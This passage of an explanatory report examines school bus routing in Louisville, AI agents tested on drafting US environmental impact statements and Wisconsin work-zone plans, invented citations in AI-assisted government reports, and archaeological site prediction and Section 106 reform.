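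AlphaRoute also accused Prismatic Services of a conflict of interest, because both companies advise school districts on bus routes. Prieto replied that her firm "sells neither algorithms nor routing software". But Prismatic was working for Anne Arundel County in Maryland, which the audit presents as a better example, and several Louisville board members wanted to hire the firm to help with the next routes. These interests are a reason for caution about the auditors' own estimates, but less so about the GPS records or AlphaRoute's notes in the spreadsheet.

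The district's managers accepted 16 of 17 recommendations, according to Louisville Public Media's *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit*. They had begun to hire an in-house routing team and to equip buses with GPS, cameras and routing software that work together. But they rejected Prieto's advice that better routes could make bus service cuts unnecessary. The operations chief, Rob Fulk, said her claim that the district was short of only 17 drivers was "patently false".

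### Who lost their buses

On 10 April 2024 the school board voted to end buses to most magnet schools and to "traditional" schools, which also take students by choice. LEO Weekly (2024) reports that the vote was 4–3, split along racial lines, and affected more than 14,000 students. Louisville Public Media's *What happens to students when the school district cuts buses* (2024) reports that the cut covered nearly all of 18,000 students. Only Central and Western high schools kept their buses, because at least 75% of their students qualified for free or reduced-price lunch (WDRB's *JCPS board votes to cut transportation for some magnet, traditional schools*).

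The auditors had warned that cutting these buses would be unfair to families who could not drive their children. Members of a community committee told Louisville Public Media that the plan had failed their racial equity review in November and February. A group of senior district staff then passed it in March. James Craig, a board member who voted for the cut, argued that starting another year with more routes than drivers would be negligent. His concern was reasonable after what happened in August, but the cut shifted the burden of getting children to school from the district to families.

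That burden fell unevenly. Early figures suggested that about 1,000 students, most of them low-income students and students of colour, would have to leave their magnet schools. Louisville Public Media's *Black, Latino, low-income and immigrant students most likely to leave magnets* (2024) reported the same pattern in a district survey. One mother expected to sleep less than three hours a night so she could drive her daughter to school between work shifts. Another changed careers to drive her two daughters, according to WDRB. The district offered payments to some families who drove their own children, but the payments could not help parents who had no car or could not leave work.

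Staff had considered keeping buses for low-income magnet students only, but had told the board that the alternatives were not feasible or did not save enough routes (Louisville Public Media, 2024). In January 2025 the board unanimously adopted a version of this idea, restoring buses for low-income students at three high schools and for all students at three elementary and middle schools. About 70 drivers from TARC, the city's public bus agency, made this possible. The district had hoped to restore some buses in September 2024, but delays in certifying these drivers postponed the return until March 2025 (Louisville Public Media, *Back on the bus*, 2025).

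The restored service reached fewer students than planned. The district planned 60 routes for 2,900 students, according to *JCPS plans to restore busing for some Manual and other magnet students*, an article in the student newspaper Manual RedEye. It started 56 routes for around 1,000 students, WDRB reports. Students who had left these schools could not return until the next school year.

### Where things stood in 2026

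The district has not restored the bus service it offered before 2024. For 2026–27, Jefferson County Public Schools still limits buses at the three high schools to students who qualify for free or reduced-price lunch. Students at their assigned local schools are eligible, as are those at Central, Western and some special programmes. In July 2026, the district introduced a new app that lets families track their bus (Compton, in *JCPS rolls out new bus-tracking app ahead of school year*).

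An app that lets parents track a bus cannot correct a stop in a dangerous place. In August 2026 the district moved the stop of a sixth-grader on crutches from her family's driveway to a place she could reach only by walking along a road with no pavement. The district turned down four requests to move it back, according to WDRB. It reversed the decision less than 24 hours after the station reported it, and blamed a mapping error (Schanie, in *JCPS blames mapping error for moving 6th grader's bus stop*).

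## AI agents that draft environmental impact statements

A chapter of an environmental impact statement (EIS) is harder to check than the computer-generated timetables in Boston and Louisville, which families could compare with their own mornings. A paragraph in an EIS can read well and still put a wetland in the wrong place. Saren (2025), in *Using AI in NEPA Review*, reports that US federal agencies have begun pilot programmes that use AI to prepare these statements. One of the largest efforts to build and test such tools is PermitAI, a project of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State, funded by the US Department of Energy's policy office.

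### PermitAI and its archive

PermitAI, once called PolicyAI, began as a pilot to bring together records of past NEPA decisions. *Workshop Summary Report on Using AI Tools to Improve the Efficiency* (Nally, Parker and colleagues, 2025) reports that many were in separate agency databases or not publicly available online. The PermitAI team converts the records into searchable text, labels them to a common standard and adds them to an archive called NEPATEC. It published the first version in June 2024, and by April 2025 the archive held more than 80,000 documents. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) gives two later totals, more than 120,000 and more than 140,000. The records cover over 50 years.

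Federal reviewers can search the archive in ordinary language with a tool called SearchNEPA. Someone planning a bridge could look up how earlier projects protected the same species of fish. Old documents can mislead, because a final EIS may have replaced a draft, the rules may have changed, or a court may have rejected the analysis. If a search returned Wisconsin's 2014 statement on Highway 23 without the 2015 ruling, a reader could copy an explanation of traffic forecasts that a judge had found inadequate. At a 2025 workshop for environmental practitioners, Sameera Horawalavithana, one of PermitAI's lead researchers, called this a major challenge and said the team hoped to connect the documents to records of lawsuits.

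### An earlier test with questions and answers

The laboratory tested whether AI could answer questions about an EIS before testing whether it could write parts of one. Meyur, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting*, built a test called NEPAQuAD from nine published statements. Experts chose ten passages from each, and the language model GPT-4 wrote questions and answers about them. The researchers kept 1,590 questions, about half of which had yes-or-no answers. Experts checked a sample of 100 and accepted 93 of the answers.

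Five language models then answered the questions under four conditions. The table shows the scores of two of them.

| What the model received | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|
| The question alone | 67% | 63% |
| The whole EIS | 64% | 66% |
| Three passages found by a search program | 74% | 75% |
| The passage the question came from | 77% | 81% |

GPT-4 did slightly worse with the whole statement than with no document. One reason may be that the researchers had to shorten the longest statements to fit the model's input limit. The scores also overstate the models' ability, since guessing gets about half of the yes-or-no questions right. Newer models have long surpassed these ones, but the test showed how much depends on finding the right page in a document that can run to nearly 900 pages, which coding agents are better equipped to do.

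### What the agents had to write

In the laboratory's next test, *DraftNEPABench*, Acharya, Lakha and colleagues gave coding agents 102 drafting tasks. Each task was to write a subsection that already existed in a published EIS. OpenAI, which makes one of the agents, helped design the test, and one of its employees co-wrote the paper. The researchers presented the work at a computing conference in May 2026.

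The statements came from 19 lead agencies, which are in charge of the reviews. Eighteen are federal and one is a Hawaii state agency. Five tasks each come from the U.S. Department of Transportation and the Federal Aviation Administration, so about a tenth of the test comes directly from transport agencies.

Nineteen experts experienced in writing these statements prepared the tasks. Each task describes the project, lists the sources to use (six on average), gives detailed instructions and specifies what a good draft must contain. One task is to describe land use and scenery at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The instructions require five paragraphs, with the second covering what the public can see of the site, including its lights at night, so the expert had decided which facts mattered before the agent began.

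The agent then works through these steps:

1. Read the task and write a plan.
2. Convert the sources into text and search them for relevant facts.
3. Extract any useful maps or figures.
4. Write the draft.
5. Check it against the instructions and produce the final files.

The three agents were OpenAI's Codex CLI (running GPT-5), Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and Anthropic's Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.5), all using language models from 2025. For comparison, the researchers also had each model write without an agent, using passages found by a search program. Each agent wrote five drafts for every task, and average times ranged from eight to 14 minutes per draft.

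### How the drafts scored

The scale ran from 1 (missing or seriously flawed) through 3 (partially correct) to 5 (fully correct and complete). The experts wrote more than 350 criteria, which the researchers sorted into accuracy, clarity, references and structure. The three language models that had written the drafts also scored them. Each model scored every draft five times, using the published subsection as the standard.

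For a subset of 25 tasks, the expert who wrote each task scored one draft from each agent without knowing which agent had produced it. The table gives the average scores that Acharya and colleagues report.

| Writer | Scored by | Accuracy | Clarity | References | Structure | Overall |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | Language models | 3.47 | 4.54 | 3.64 | 3.88 | 3.75 |
| Claude Code | Experts | 4.12 | 4.09 | 4.08 | 3.94 | 4.10 |
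| Codex CLI | Language models | 2.92 | 4.20 | 3.23 | 3.52 | 3.27 |
| Codex CLI | Experts | 3.06 | 3.18 | 3.22 | 3.43 | 3.19 |
| Gemini CLI | Language models | 2.62 | 3.90 | 2.37 | 3.38 | 2.90 |
| Gemini CLI | Experts | 3.30 | 3.62 | 2.76 | 3.75 | 3.43 |
| GPT-5 without an agent | Language models | 1.90 | 4.11 | 3.04 | 1.63 | 2.41 |

All three agents scored higher than the models working without an agent, mostly because their drafts were better organised and more accurate. GPT-5 on its own (bottom row) averaged 4.11 for clarity but only 1.90 for accuracy. This gap is worrying for reviewers because it means clear writing gives them little help in telling a correct draft from a wrong one.

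The experts' scores probably overstate how well the agents usually perform. Experts had no time to read all five drafts for each task, so the researchers gave them the one language-model judges had scored highest. An agency that ran an agent once would get an average draft, unless it generated several and had a program choose among them.

#### Did the judges agree with the experts?

The experts ranked Claude Code first, and so did all three language-model judges, including the two made by Anthropic's competitors. A judge's preference for its own company's model is therefore unlikely to have decided the winner. OpenAI's part in the project doesn't seem to have helped its agent, Codex CLI, which the judges placed second and the experts placed last, behind Gemini CLI. Acharya and colleagues describe the agreement on ranking as moderate to strong. That description is generous, because there were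 only three agents and the experts and judges disagreed on the order of two of them.

The paper also measures the average gap between a language-model judge's score and an expert's score for the same draft. It was between 0.54 and 0.86 points, depending on the judge and the agent. Comparing only average scores can hide these gaps. If a judge gives three drafts 4, 3 and 2, and an expert gives them 3, 4 and 2, both average 3, yet the average gap is 0.67 and they disagree about which draft is best. Language-model judges may be good enough to compare agents over a hundred tasks, but they are a weaker basis for deciding that a particular chapter is ready to publish.

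The judges were stricter than the experts about accuracy, partly because some published statements contained outdated information and the judges marked down drafts that had found something newer. The experts had instructions to accept newer facts. The experts were stricter about clarity with every agent, and they scored Codex CLI a whole point lower than the judges did. The public has to read these documents too, and a high clarity score from a language model may not mean that people who live beside a project would find them clear.

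Because the experts were scoring drafts for tasks they had written themselves, the researchers asked other experts to score 33 of the drafts. The second group gave lower scores for accuracy and higher scores for structure and references, but its overall scores were similar.

### Where the drafts went wrong

Each agent had different weaknesses. Gemini CLI followed outlines well but put data in the wrong place, was vague about geography, made citation mistakes and used stock phrases that could describe almost any project. Codex CLI wrote concisely, but while some of its sections were usable with almost no changes, others needed more work than writing them without AI. Claude Code's drafts were sometimes as good as or better than the published text, but they still contained occasional data errors and were often wordy, which is a practical problem in documents with page limits.

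The agents were also more reliable on simpler descriptions of existing conditions, such as air quality, than on sections that required combining data from several places or weighing evidence.

This seems to conflict with another result. The experts rated how much effort 100 of the tasks would take a person, and the agents' scores on the hard tasks were similar to or higher than their scores on the easy ones. One judge's average score for Claude Code rose from 3.82 on the easiest tasks to 4.27 on the hardest. Acharya and colleagues suggest that tasks that are complex for people may come with more structure and clearer constraints, which help an agent. If so, the experts had already done some of the hardest thinking when they wrote the instructions.

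All three companies have released better models since the test, and the paper says its results might now be different. Accuracy on tasks like these has probably improved. Even with a newer model, somebody would still have to decide what the section should cover.

### One to five hours per subsection

The project's best-known figure comes from OpenAI (2026), which announced that the experts had found agents could save as much as one to five hours of drafting per subsection, a reduction of up to roughly 15%. OpenAI credits all 19 experts but does not explain how they reached the figure. The benchmark paper reports how long the agents took, but not how long people take to write a subsection or to check and correct an agent's draft, so the figure is best treated as an expert estimate.

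Measuring whether agents' drafts save time would require two groups of comparable subsections, one that experts write themselves and one that they start from agents' drafts. Researchers would count all the hours until each subsection was fit to publish, including time spent checking, so that the Codex CLI drafts that needed more work than a fresh start would count as time lost.

Even if the 15% figure is accurate, it would shorten a review only slightly. Suppose a review lasts 30 months and drafting takes six of them. Cutting drafting time by 15% would save about 27 days. OpenAI expects the average time to approval to fall "from months to weeks" eventually, which would also require much faster field surveys, consultation and decisions. Biologists spend some of the review time waiting for the nesting season, and tribes spend some of it considering whether to disclose where a sacred place is.

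Reports on tools already in use have the same gap. Idaho National Laboratory has a program that drafts project descriptions for categorical exclusions, the lightest level of NEPA study. One developer built it in about a week and a half. Nally and colleagues report that it saves considerable time but give no figures. Paces, a software company, says its tool produces the first draft of an environmental report for a local energy permit in under 20 minutes, compared with two to 12 weeks by hand. The 20 minutes do not include the review that its experts then carry out.

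Paces' chief executive, James McWalter, presented the tool at the 2025 workshop, where an audience member worried that permitting would become a matter of ticking boxes and argued that its purpose was to consult the public before making a decision. McWalter replied that he saw the main purpose as getting projects built as quickly as possible once they met the rules, and that involving more parties slowed this down. Paces had no plans to add public engagement to its reports. If McWalter is right, a correct report in 20 minutes is nearly all gain. But if permitting is meant to consult the public, the weeks before a decision are partly for hearing from people whose knowledge is not in any database, and a faster draft is useful only if that still happens.

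### What the test could not show

OpenAI says the benchmark tests well-specified tasks with the relevant material available, without the full ambiguity of real permitting decisions. Much of an environmental specialist's work is finding out which studies are missing, which are too old and which disagree. OpenAI warns that agents may not point out such problems unless instructed to.

Because the published statement is the standard, an agent that overlooks the same effect as the original authors can also get full marks, while one that notices it may gain nothing. Some published subsections lacked citations. The agents also had web access, so they might have found the statement they were supposed to be rewriting. Acharya and colleagues do not report checking for this.

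The choice of subsections matters most for questions of human judgement. Of the 100 tasks that the experts rated, 53 require only a description of existing conditions. Seven tasks cover social and economic conditions, and seven cover cultural and historic resources. Of all 102 tasks, only three come from a statement of purpose and need, one from a discussion of alternatives, and three from plans for mitigation (measures that reduce harm). The researchers chose few tasks of these last three kinds because they depend heavily on what the agency and the applicant want.

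A few words in those sections can also change the outcome. If the purpose of a road project is "to carry the traffic forecast for 2050", the forecast may rule out passing lanes, as it first did on Highway 23. If the purpose is "to reduce serious crashes", passing lanes and safer junctions remain among the alternatives. An agent could write either sentence fluently, but choosing between them means deciding what the road is for. Comparing the agent's draft with the published text only shows whether the agent repeated the choice officials had already made.

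#### A neighbourhood lunch that no document mentions

In the earlier imagined example, planners want to widen a highway between two towns. An agent has to draft the subsection on a neighbourhood called Millside, using census tables, a land-use map, a noise study and the traffic forecast. It writes that Millside has 600 residents and one church, that the project would demolish no homes, and that traffic noise would rise slightly. Every statement is correct and has a citation.

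The church hall serves a cheap lunch, and 70 older people walk to it from the other side of the highway, but none of the sources includes either fact. The wider road would close the gap in the median where they cross. Crossing at the nearest traffic lights instead would add 12 minutes to each walk, or 28 hours a day over 140 crossings, and some people would stop going.

If the published statement also left out the lunches, the draft could score 5 on every criterion. A reviewer who compared each sentence with its source would find nothing to correct. Somebody would have to visit at midday or talk to the people who run the hall to discover the problem. The project could then keep the gap open or add a crossing.

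An agent can still help if its instructions require it to list what the sources do not cover. It might report that no study had counted people crossing on foot, which would give a specialist a reason to go and look. But the list only helps if someone has time to follow it up.

A consultant who wrote the subsection from the same four documents would also have missed the lunches. Some state practitioners told Yarbrough and Smith-Colin that colleagues already assessed communities from data without visiting them. The effect of these agents therefore depends largely on how agencies use any time they save. Specialists could spend it in places like Millside. Participants at the 2025 workshop feared instead that staff cuts would leave fewer experts to check the tools, and that automation would remove the junior jobs in which people learn to check them.

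### Road-work plans in Wisconsin

*Large Language Model-Assisted Preparation of Transportation Management Plans* (Sheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a document closer to daily transport work, using 843 Wisconsin Department of Transportation (WisDOT) plans from 2019 to 2025. A transportation management plan sets out how to keep traffic moving and people safe around road works, through measures such as lane closures, detours and warning signs. It is not a NEPA document, but these measures can affect whether a shop loses its customers for a summer.

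They trained six open language models on about nine-tenths of this material and tested them on the rest. Each model received the first three sections of a plan, which describe the project and the existing road, and had to write the next six. These models are much smaller than those in DraftNEPABench and, unlike coding agents, do not search files. The researchers ran them on their own computers to keep project details private.

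The study compares the measures a model proposed with those the engineers had chosen, using two percentages:

- Recall is the share of the engineers' measures that the model also proposed.
- Precision is the share of the model's measures that the engineers had chosen.

In one example, the engineers chose 16 measures for the work zone. The model proposed 19, of which 14 matched. Recall was 14 ÷ 16, or 88%, and precision was 14 ÷ 19, or 74%. Most results were much worse. Across the test plans, no model averaged above 41% recall or 33% precision for work-zone measures. Scores were higher for public announcements and emergency response, where plans tend to repeat the same few items.

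A model's choice can differ from the engineers' without being wrong. In the same example, the engineers narrowed the lanes while the model narrowed the shoulder, and either might work on some roads. Practitioners could have judged which differences mattered, but none were asked to rate the drafts. The study is fairly good evidence that these models often depart from what engineers chose, but weak evidence about how useful the drafts would be in an office.

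In one of the failures, the engineers had listed four measures costing $2,500 in total and left the column for reasons blank. The model listed six measures costing $52,000, only two of which matched the engineers' list. It proposed closing the road completely, where the engineers had planned to keep one lane open with flaggers directing traffic. It also gave a reason for every measure, such as that the work would take place in three stages, which nothing in the supplied information supported. A reviewer would have to catch these errors, and one who knew the road probably would, but one who didn't might find the detail reassuring.

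Sheng and colleagues report that the models write all six sections in under two minutes, while the usual process takes days or weeks. The usual process includes time for several rounds of review by senior engineers, which the two-minute figure does not cover.

### Invented citations

Language models sometimes cite works that do not exist. In *Beyond the hype*, the slides of a talk, the environmental consultant Schramm (2026) states that agencies are already receiving AI-generated environmental reports with fabricated citations, incorrect references to regulations and generic text that ignores the site. Schramm names no report or agency and gives no count, so readers cannot check the claim or tell how common the problem is. The 2025 workshop report listed nonexistent sources as a risk of using AI but described no actual case. Schramm also co-wrote that report, so it does not independently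 confirm the claim.

Better-documented cases come from other parts of government. South Africa withdrew a draft national policy on AI in April 2026 after readers found that at least six of its 67 sources were invented, according to iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations*. The consulting firm Deloitte refunded $290,000 of the $440,000 it had charged the Australian government for a report with false references, and confirmed that generative AI had caused errors in its citations. In the United States, the "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health cited papers that do not exist (Tuquero, 2025, *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report*). Invented sources got past the people who approved these documents, which makes Schramm's account believable, but these cases do not show how many environmental statements have the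 same fault.

DraftNEPABench offers firmer evidence of a related problem. The experts rated Gemini CLI's references only 2.76 on average, even though they read its best drafts and the agent had a list of sources to work from. The experts complained about inaccurate citations, which can include a real source attached to the wrong fact.

That kind of error is harder to find than an invented title. A library search or a simple program can show that a paper does not exist, but if a draft cites a genuine bat survey from the wrong county, somebody has to read the survey and know where the project is. Schramm concludes that practitioners should not use AI to draft whole NEPA sections, and should keep it for tasks such as formatting and, with review, summarising large datasets. Judging by Claude Code's scores, that rule seems too strict for a routine description of air quality, provided that a specialist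 checks the draft against its sources, but such a check would not be enough for a section like the one on Millside.

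## AI and archaeological models that search for historic and tribal sites

The agents in DraftNEPABench worked from sources that an expert had picked. Planners looking for historic places have to find the sources first, because federal agencies, states and tribes keep separate records. Retrieval software can collect existing records, while a predictive model estimates where unrecorded sites are likely to be. The US government is building an AI platform for retrieval, and Minnesota has used a predictive model on road projects since 1997.

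### The planned federal platform

The Advisory Council on Historic Preservation (ACHP) is the federal agency that writes the rules for Section 106 review of historic places. Its *Cultural Resources Data Platform Fact Sheet* (15 July 2026) describes an AI platform for people who plan infrastructure. Work began in March 2026 with a survey of the available data. The agency plans to build a prototype and test it with partners that supply data, and expects to launch the platform by 30 September 2027, the end of the 2027 fiscal year.

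ACHP intends the platform to:

- retrieve records of historic places from separate databases, including any information on whether people have surveyed an area before
- combine them with map layers and satellite data
- write a research report on the historic properties near a project and the possible effects on them
- simulate those effects visually
- help planners compare changes to a site or route

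For the imagined highway widening, a planner might enter the corridor into the tool and receive a report that lists an old mill on the south side. The planner could then consider a route further north before paying engineers to design either one.

The fact sheet lists three Google components: "agentic deep research" (AI agents that search many sources and write up the results), geographic reasoning and generative AI. It does not explain how the agency will measure the platform's errors. The reports could have the same faults as AI-drafted environmental statements, such as a real source cited for the wrong place. Omitting a site would be more serious than inventing one, because a road may then be built through it, whereas an invented site would waste about a day of searching. The slides in ACHP's *Cultural Resources Data Platform* (2026), from a February meeting, list "Mandatory human oversight"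 as a safeguard but do not specify who would check a report or whether that person could reject it.

The ACHP plans to start with public datasets and other non-sensitive data, so early users will see a map that lacks many of the places most in need of protection. The agency promises to develop security protocols that restrict access to information about archaeological sites and places of significance to tribes. According to the slides, these controls would be in place before any sensitive data is added. The platform would link to state and tribal databases, but the agency would not hold copies of them.

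### How Minnesota's model predicts sites

Minnesota's department of transportation (MnDOT) began developing MnModel in 1995, with $4.5 million from the Federal Highway Administration. *Predictive Modeling Streamlines Archaeological Site Review for Mn/DOT* (Hobbs, 2004) describes the problem MnModel was meant to solve: archaeologists had been surveying large areas that often had little chance of containing a site. They surveyed after engineers had designed the road, so a find could mean an expensive redesign.

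MnModel is a statistical model and not AI in the current sense. It combines 20 regional models, because people probably chose different places to live in different parts of the state. MnDOT's *MnModel History* describes the third version, which the department released in 1998 and used for 20 years. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Divide the state into cells 30 metres across.
2. Record environmental variables for each cell.
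3. In each region, use the known archaeological sites to find which combination of variables, with which weights, best predicts where sites occur. The technique is stepwise logistic regression, which adds and removes variables one at a time.
4. Apply the weights to every cell and sort the cells into zones of high, medium and low probability.

Logistic regression turns a weighted sum, *s*, into a probability between 0 and 1:

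probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Suppose that in one region *s* = 1 − 2 × (kilometres to water) − 0.1 × (slope in degrees). A cell 100 metres from a lake on a 3-degree slope has an *s* of 0.5 and a probability of 62%. A cell two kilometres from water on a 5-degree slope has an *s* of −3.5 and a probability of 3%.

Archaeologists choose the variables and the sites the computer learns from, and the computer calculates the weights. According to MnDOT's *Archaeology*, they assumed that hunter-gatherers spent most of their time where they could find water, food and shelter. For the fourth version, which MnDOT finished in 2019, the team added better terrain data and reconstructed past vegetation, lakes and rivers. A camp that is now far from water may once have stood beside a lake that has dried up.

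MnDOT uses the results to decide where to survey and to suggest routes that are less likely to damage sites. It reports that this has sped up approvals, cut costs and protected sites better, but gives no figures for these benefits.

### Measuring the model's accuracy

A model could "find" every site by marking the whole state as high probability, which would help nobody. Archaeologists therefore use a statistic called gain, which also takes account of how much land the model marks:

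gain = 1 − (share of land in the zone ÷ share of known sites in the zone)

In the fourth version, the high-probability zone covers 13% of Minnesota and contains 95% of its known sites. The gain is 1 − (13 ÷ 95), or 0.86. A random 13% of the land would contain about 13% of the sites on average, for a gain of zero. MnDOT's original target was 85% of sites in no more than 33% of the land, a gain of 0.61.

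MnDOT's *Project Results* expresses gain as a percentage "better than by random chance". It gives a range for each version, presumably because accuracy varied between regions.

| Version | Area covered | Better than chance |
|---|---|---:|
| Phase 1 (1996) | 27 counties | 22–54% |
| Phase 2 (1997) | Whole state | 28–89% |
| Phase 3 (1998) | Whole state | 44–90% |
| Phase 4 (2019) | Whole state | 78–96% |

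The lowest figure rose from 28% in the first statewide version to 78% in the latest, so the weakest results improved most. But a high gain doesn't guarantee that a model finds most sites. A zone with 4.1% of the land and only 30% of the sites also has a gain of 0.86, so planners need to see both percentages. Even MnModel's 95% would leave 500 of every 10,000 known sites outside the high-probability zone.

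### When an empty map means nobody looked

All these figures count only known sites, and people can only record sites where they have searched. The numbers below are for an imaginary county where archaeologists have surveyed half of the land near rivers but only 2% of the upland.

| | River land | Upland |
|---|---:|---:|
| Area (square miles) | 100 | 900 |
| Sites that exist | 200 | 300 |
| Area surveyed (square miles) | 50 | 18 |
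| Sites on the map | 100 | 6 |

On the map, 94% of the sites are near rivers. A model that marks only the river land as high probability therefore has an apparent gain of 0.89. Its true gain is 0.75, because the river land contains only 40% of the sites that exist. Planners would think the upland held 6% of the county's sites when it held 60%.

Suppose a new road needs three square miles of a 900-square-mile upland, where archaeologists have surveyed 18 square miles and found six sites. If the surveyed land is typical of the rest and the surveyors found everything there, the road can be expected to hit about one site. Dividing the six sites by all 900 square miles would give an estimate of only 0.02, because it treats the unsurveyed land as having no sites. Calculating the better estimate requires a record of where people searched as well as what they found.

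MnModel uses such records. If a cell appears to have low potential but archaeologists have not adequately surveyed places like it, the map labels it "unknown" instead of "low". The federal platform could make the same distinction, since the ACHP plans to retrieve survey histories. But a language model might still summarise an empty search as "no known historic properties", which would be true whether archaeologists had found nothing or had never surveyed the area. The report should state which is true.

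Using a model to choose where to survey can also make the bias worse. If archaeologists search only the high-probability zone, all their new finds will be inside it, and the model will appear more accurate even if it is wrong about the rest of the state. Surveying some randomly chosen low-probability land would test the model there. MnDOT's *What is an Archaeological Predictive Model?* calls field testing essential to showing that a model is reliable.

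Missing records are a problem in the western United States, where Section 106 reviews often cover mines and power lines on public land. In Boise State Public Radio's *Tribal and state leaders oppose overhaul of historic preservation rules* (2026), Colorado's state archaeologist, Holly Norton, said that reviews often identify undocumented sites. Without a review, she said, a large project could destroy them before anyone knew they existed.

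### What a tribe or neighbourhood knows

More surveys would not find every site, because archaeologists look for physical remains such as hearths and stone tools, and a spring where people hold ceremonies may contain none. A model based on access to food and water also gives little basis for predicting which springs are sacred.

People who disagree about how to reform Section 106 agree that agencies may need tribes to identify places of religious or cultural significance. In *Reforming Section 106 of the National Historic Preservation Act*, written for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, Schifman and Mackenzie (2026) argue for a narrower and faster process. They acknowledge that an agency may not know about a place's significance "unless the Tribe identifies it". Barrington (2026), in *BAAJA's Empty Promises to Tribal Nations*, opposes such changes and goes further, writing that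 only tribal nations have the knowledge to identify their sacred places and explain what would harm them. Consultation is a courtesy that one government owes another, but it also gives an agency evidence it cannot obtain elsewhere, so a study without it is incomplete.

Some of this knowledge is confidential. Publishing the location of a burial ground can attract looters, and a tribe's own customs may limit who can know about a ceremony. The National Association of Tribal Historic Preservation Officers (NATHPO) represents the officials who carry out preservation reviews for tribes. NATHPO's *ACHP Cultural Resources Data Platform* lists four risks of the federal AI platform:

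- It could expose sensitive information or allow people to misuse it.
- Tribes could lose control over their cultural knowledge.
- Agencies could use automated tools in place of direct consultation.
- People could misinterpret Indigenous knowledge outside its tribal context.

Passwords and encryption address only part of the first risk, because a route optimiser can also reveal a site's location through the routes it suggests. If a user requests 20 routes across a valley and they all bend around the same empty field, the user can guess that something is there. The platform would have to restrict access to these results as well as the underlying map, or avoid an area large enough to hide the site's exact location. But if that area is too large, planners may lose a good route without knowing why.

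A tribe and an agency can often solve this problem by talking. The tribe might ask engineers to keep the road off one hillside without explaining which part matters, and then check a revised plan. A database entry would not allow that exchange. Sometimes there may be nothing to enter until a particular project is proposed. *BAAJA Advances the Modern-Day Termination Era*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, points out that a tribal government may have to ask elders, historians and other community members before it can judge how a project would affect a place.

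Neighbourhoods have unrecorded history too, though it is less often secret. Like the church lunches in Millside, it may be missing from every document an AI agent can search. Property records for a plain brick hall might give its age and floor area, but not that residents organised a school boycott there in 1963.

Even with a complete list of sites, people can dispute where a historic place begins and ends. Schifman and Mackenzie describe the SunZia power line, which runs for more than 500 miles across New Mexico and Arizona. Tribal governments and other groups sued over its route through Arizona's San Pedro Valley, claiming that the federal government should have determined whether the whole valley, not just separate archaeological sites within it, qualified for the National Register. A map of those sites could have helped engineers place each tower, but it could not have settled whether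 the valley as a whole qualified.

### The case for digital records

Digital records are most useful before anyone has settled on a route, when changing it costs almost nothing. Moving a road after engineers have designed it can cost millions. A planner who learns about a cemetery in the first week can avoid it, which spares the tribe or town a dispute. NATHPO notes that tribes have consistently asked for earlier engagement, better information and more efficient federal processes.

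Digital records can also speed up routine reviews. Schifman and Mackenzie report that Utah's fully digital state preservation office completes about 98% of its reviews within seven days, while offices without modern data systems are much slower. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the software, since offices also differ in funding, and it does not show whether the faster reviews found the same sites.

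Most reviews are also fairly easy. Barrington states that 98% of the 120,000 federal projects and approvals reviewed each year end with no adverse effect. A missed burial ground or a poorly chosen route can do the most damage in the other 2,400 or so. Software that clears the routine cases could give staff more time for these, if the office does not cut jobs instead.

Both sides think preservation offices need more resources. Barrington argues that the bottleneck is the offices' capacity, not consultation, because federal grants to state offices have been flat since 2023. Schifman and Mackenzie want Congress to pay for modern data systems and more capacity in state and tribal offices. This funding would help those offices respond sooner, whether or not the federal AI platform works.

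### The proposal to change who is consulted

While the ACHP was developing its platform, it proposed new rules for Section 106. Its vice chairman circulated a draft on 17 July 2026. A week later, members voted 16 to 5, with two abstentions, to advance it, according to *Section 106 Rulemaking* (2026) by the National Conference of State Historic Preservation Officers (NCSHPO). NCSHPO voted against advancing the draft.

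According to Mondaq's *ACHP Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Section 106 Tribal Consultation Regulations*, the draft would replace step-by-step consultation with a single report, in which the agency gives its findings and any proposed remedies before it asks for comments. The table compares the main groups, using the draft text in ACHP's *36 C.F.R. Part 800* (2026) and a summary by Preservation Action, an advocacy group that opposes the changes.

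| Group | Existing rules | Draft rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tribes that attach religious and cultural significance to an affected historic property | Agency must consult them | Agency must still consult them, but fewer places count as historic properties |
| State and tribal preservation officers | Take part at each step | Comment on a report the agency has written |
| Local governments | Are entitled to take part | Take part if the agency invites them |
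| Preservation groups | Can become consulting parties | Can no longer do so, according to Preservation Action |
| General public | Agency must seek and consider their views | Agency decides whether to ask for their views |

The draft's narrower definition of a historic property matters as much as the list of participants. Boise State Public Radio reports that the definition would exclude natural features such as mountains, valleys and bodies of water. A tribe that kept its general right to consultation could therefore lose it for a sacred spring. The draft would also limit the study area to places where a project causes "direct material" changes, so the review might not cover a highway that filled a ceremonial site with traffic noise without touching it. The ACHP's fact sheet suggests that the AI platform could later help assess visual and auditory effects, but agencies would have less reason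 to study those effects under the draft.

#### Arguments for and against

The ACHP has said it began the revision because the Trump administration told agencies to change or remove unduly burdensome rules. Schifman and Mackenzie, whose report came out before the draft, note that the agency had already identified long reviews, confusion over indirect effects and heavy demands on long, linear projects, which include roads.

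Schifman and Mackenzie's examples show why developers object to these reviews. SunZia's planners had to study effects on views across an area twice the size of Delaware. Developers elsewhere have paid for podcasts or a boardwalk fitness lane to make up for harm to historic places, although neither protects the places themselves. They argue that the greatest burden is not knowing how far a review will extend, how long it will last or whether a court will reopen it. Schifman and Mackenzie propose deadlines for each step and a limit, such as three miles, on how far agencies must study visual effects.

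Ira Matt, NATHPO's executive director, called the draft "an affront to Tribal sovereignty". Preservation Action predicts that it would cause more delays and lawsuits, because agencies would make decisions before hearing from people with relevant expertise. This is untested but plausible, since objections are harder to accommodate after an agency has settled on a route. NPR's *U.S. historic preservation law faces the most serious threat* (2026) reports that a coalition against weakening Section 106 had grown to 1,000 organisations by October. It also notes that the 1966 law was partly a response to highways that had displaced entire communities.

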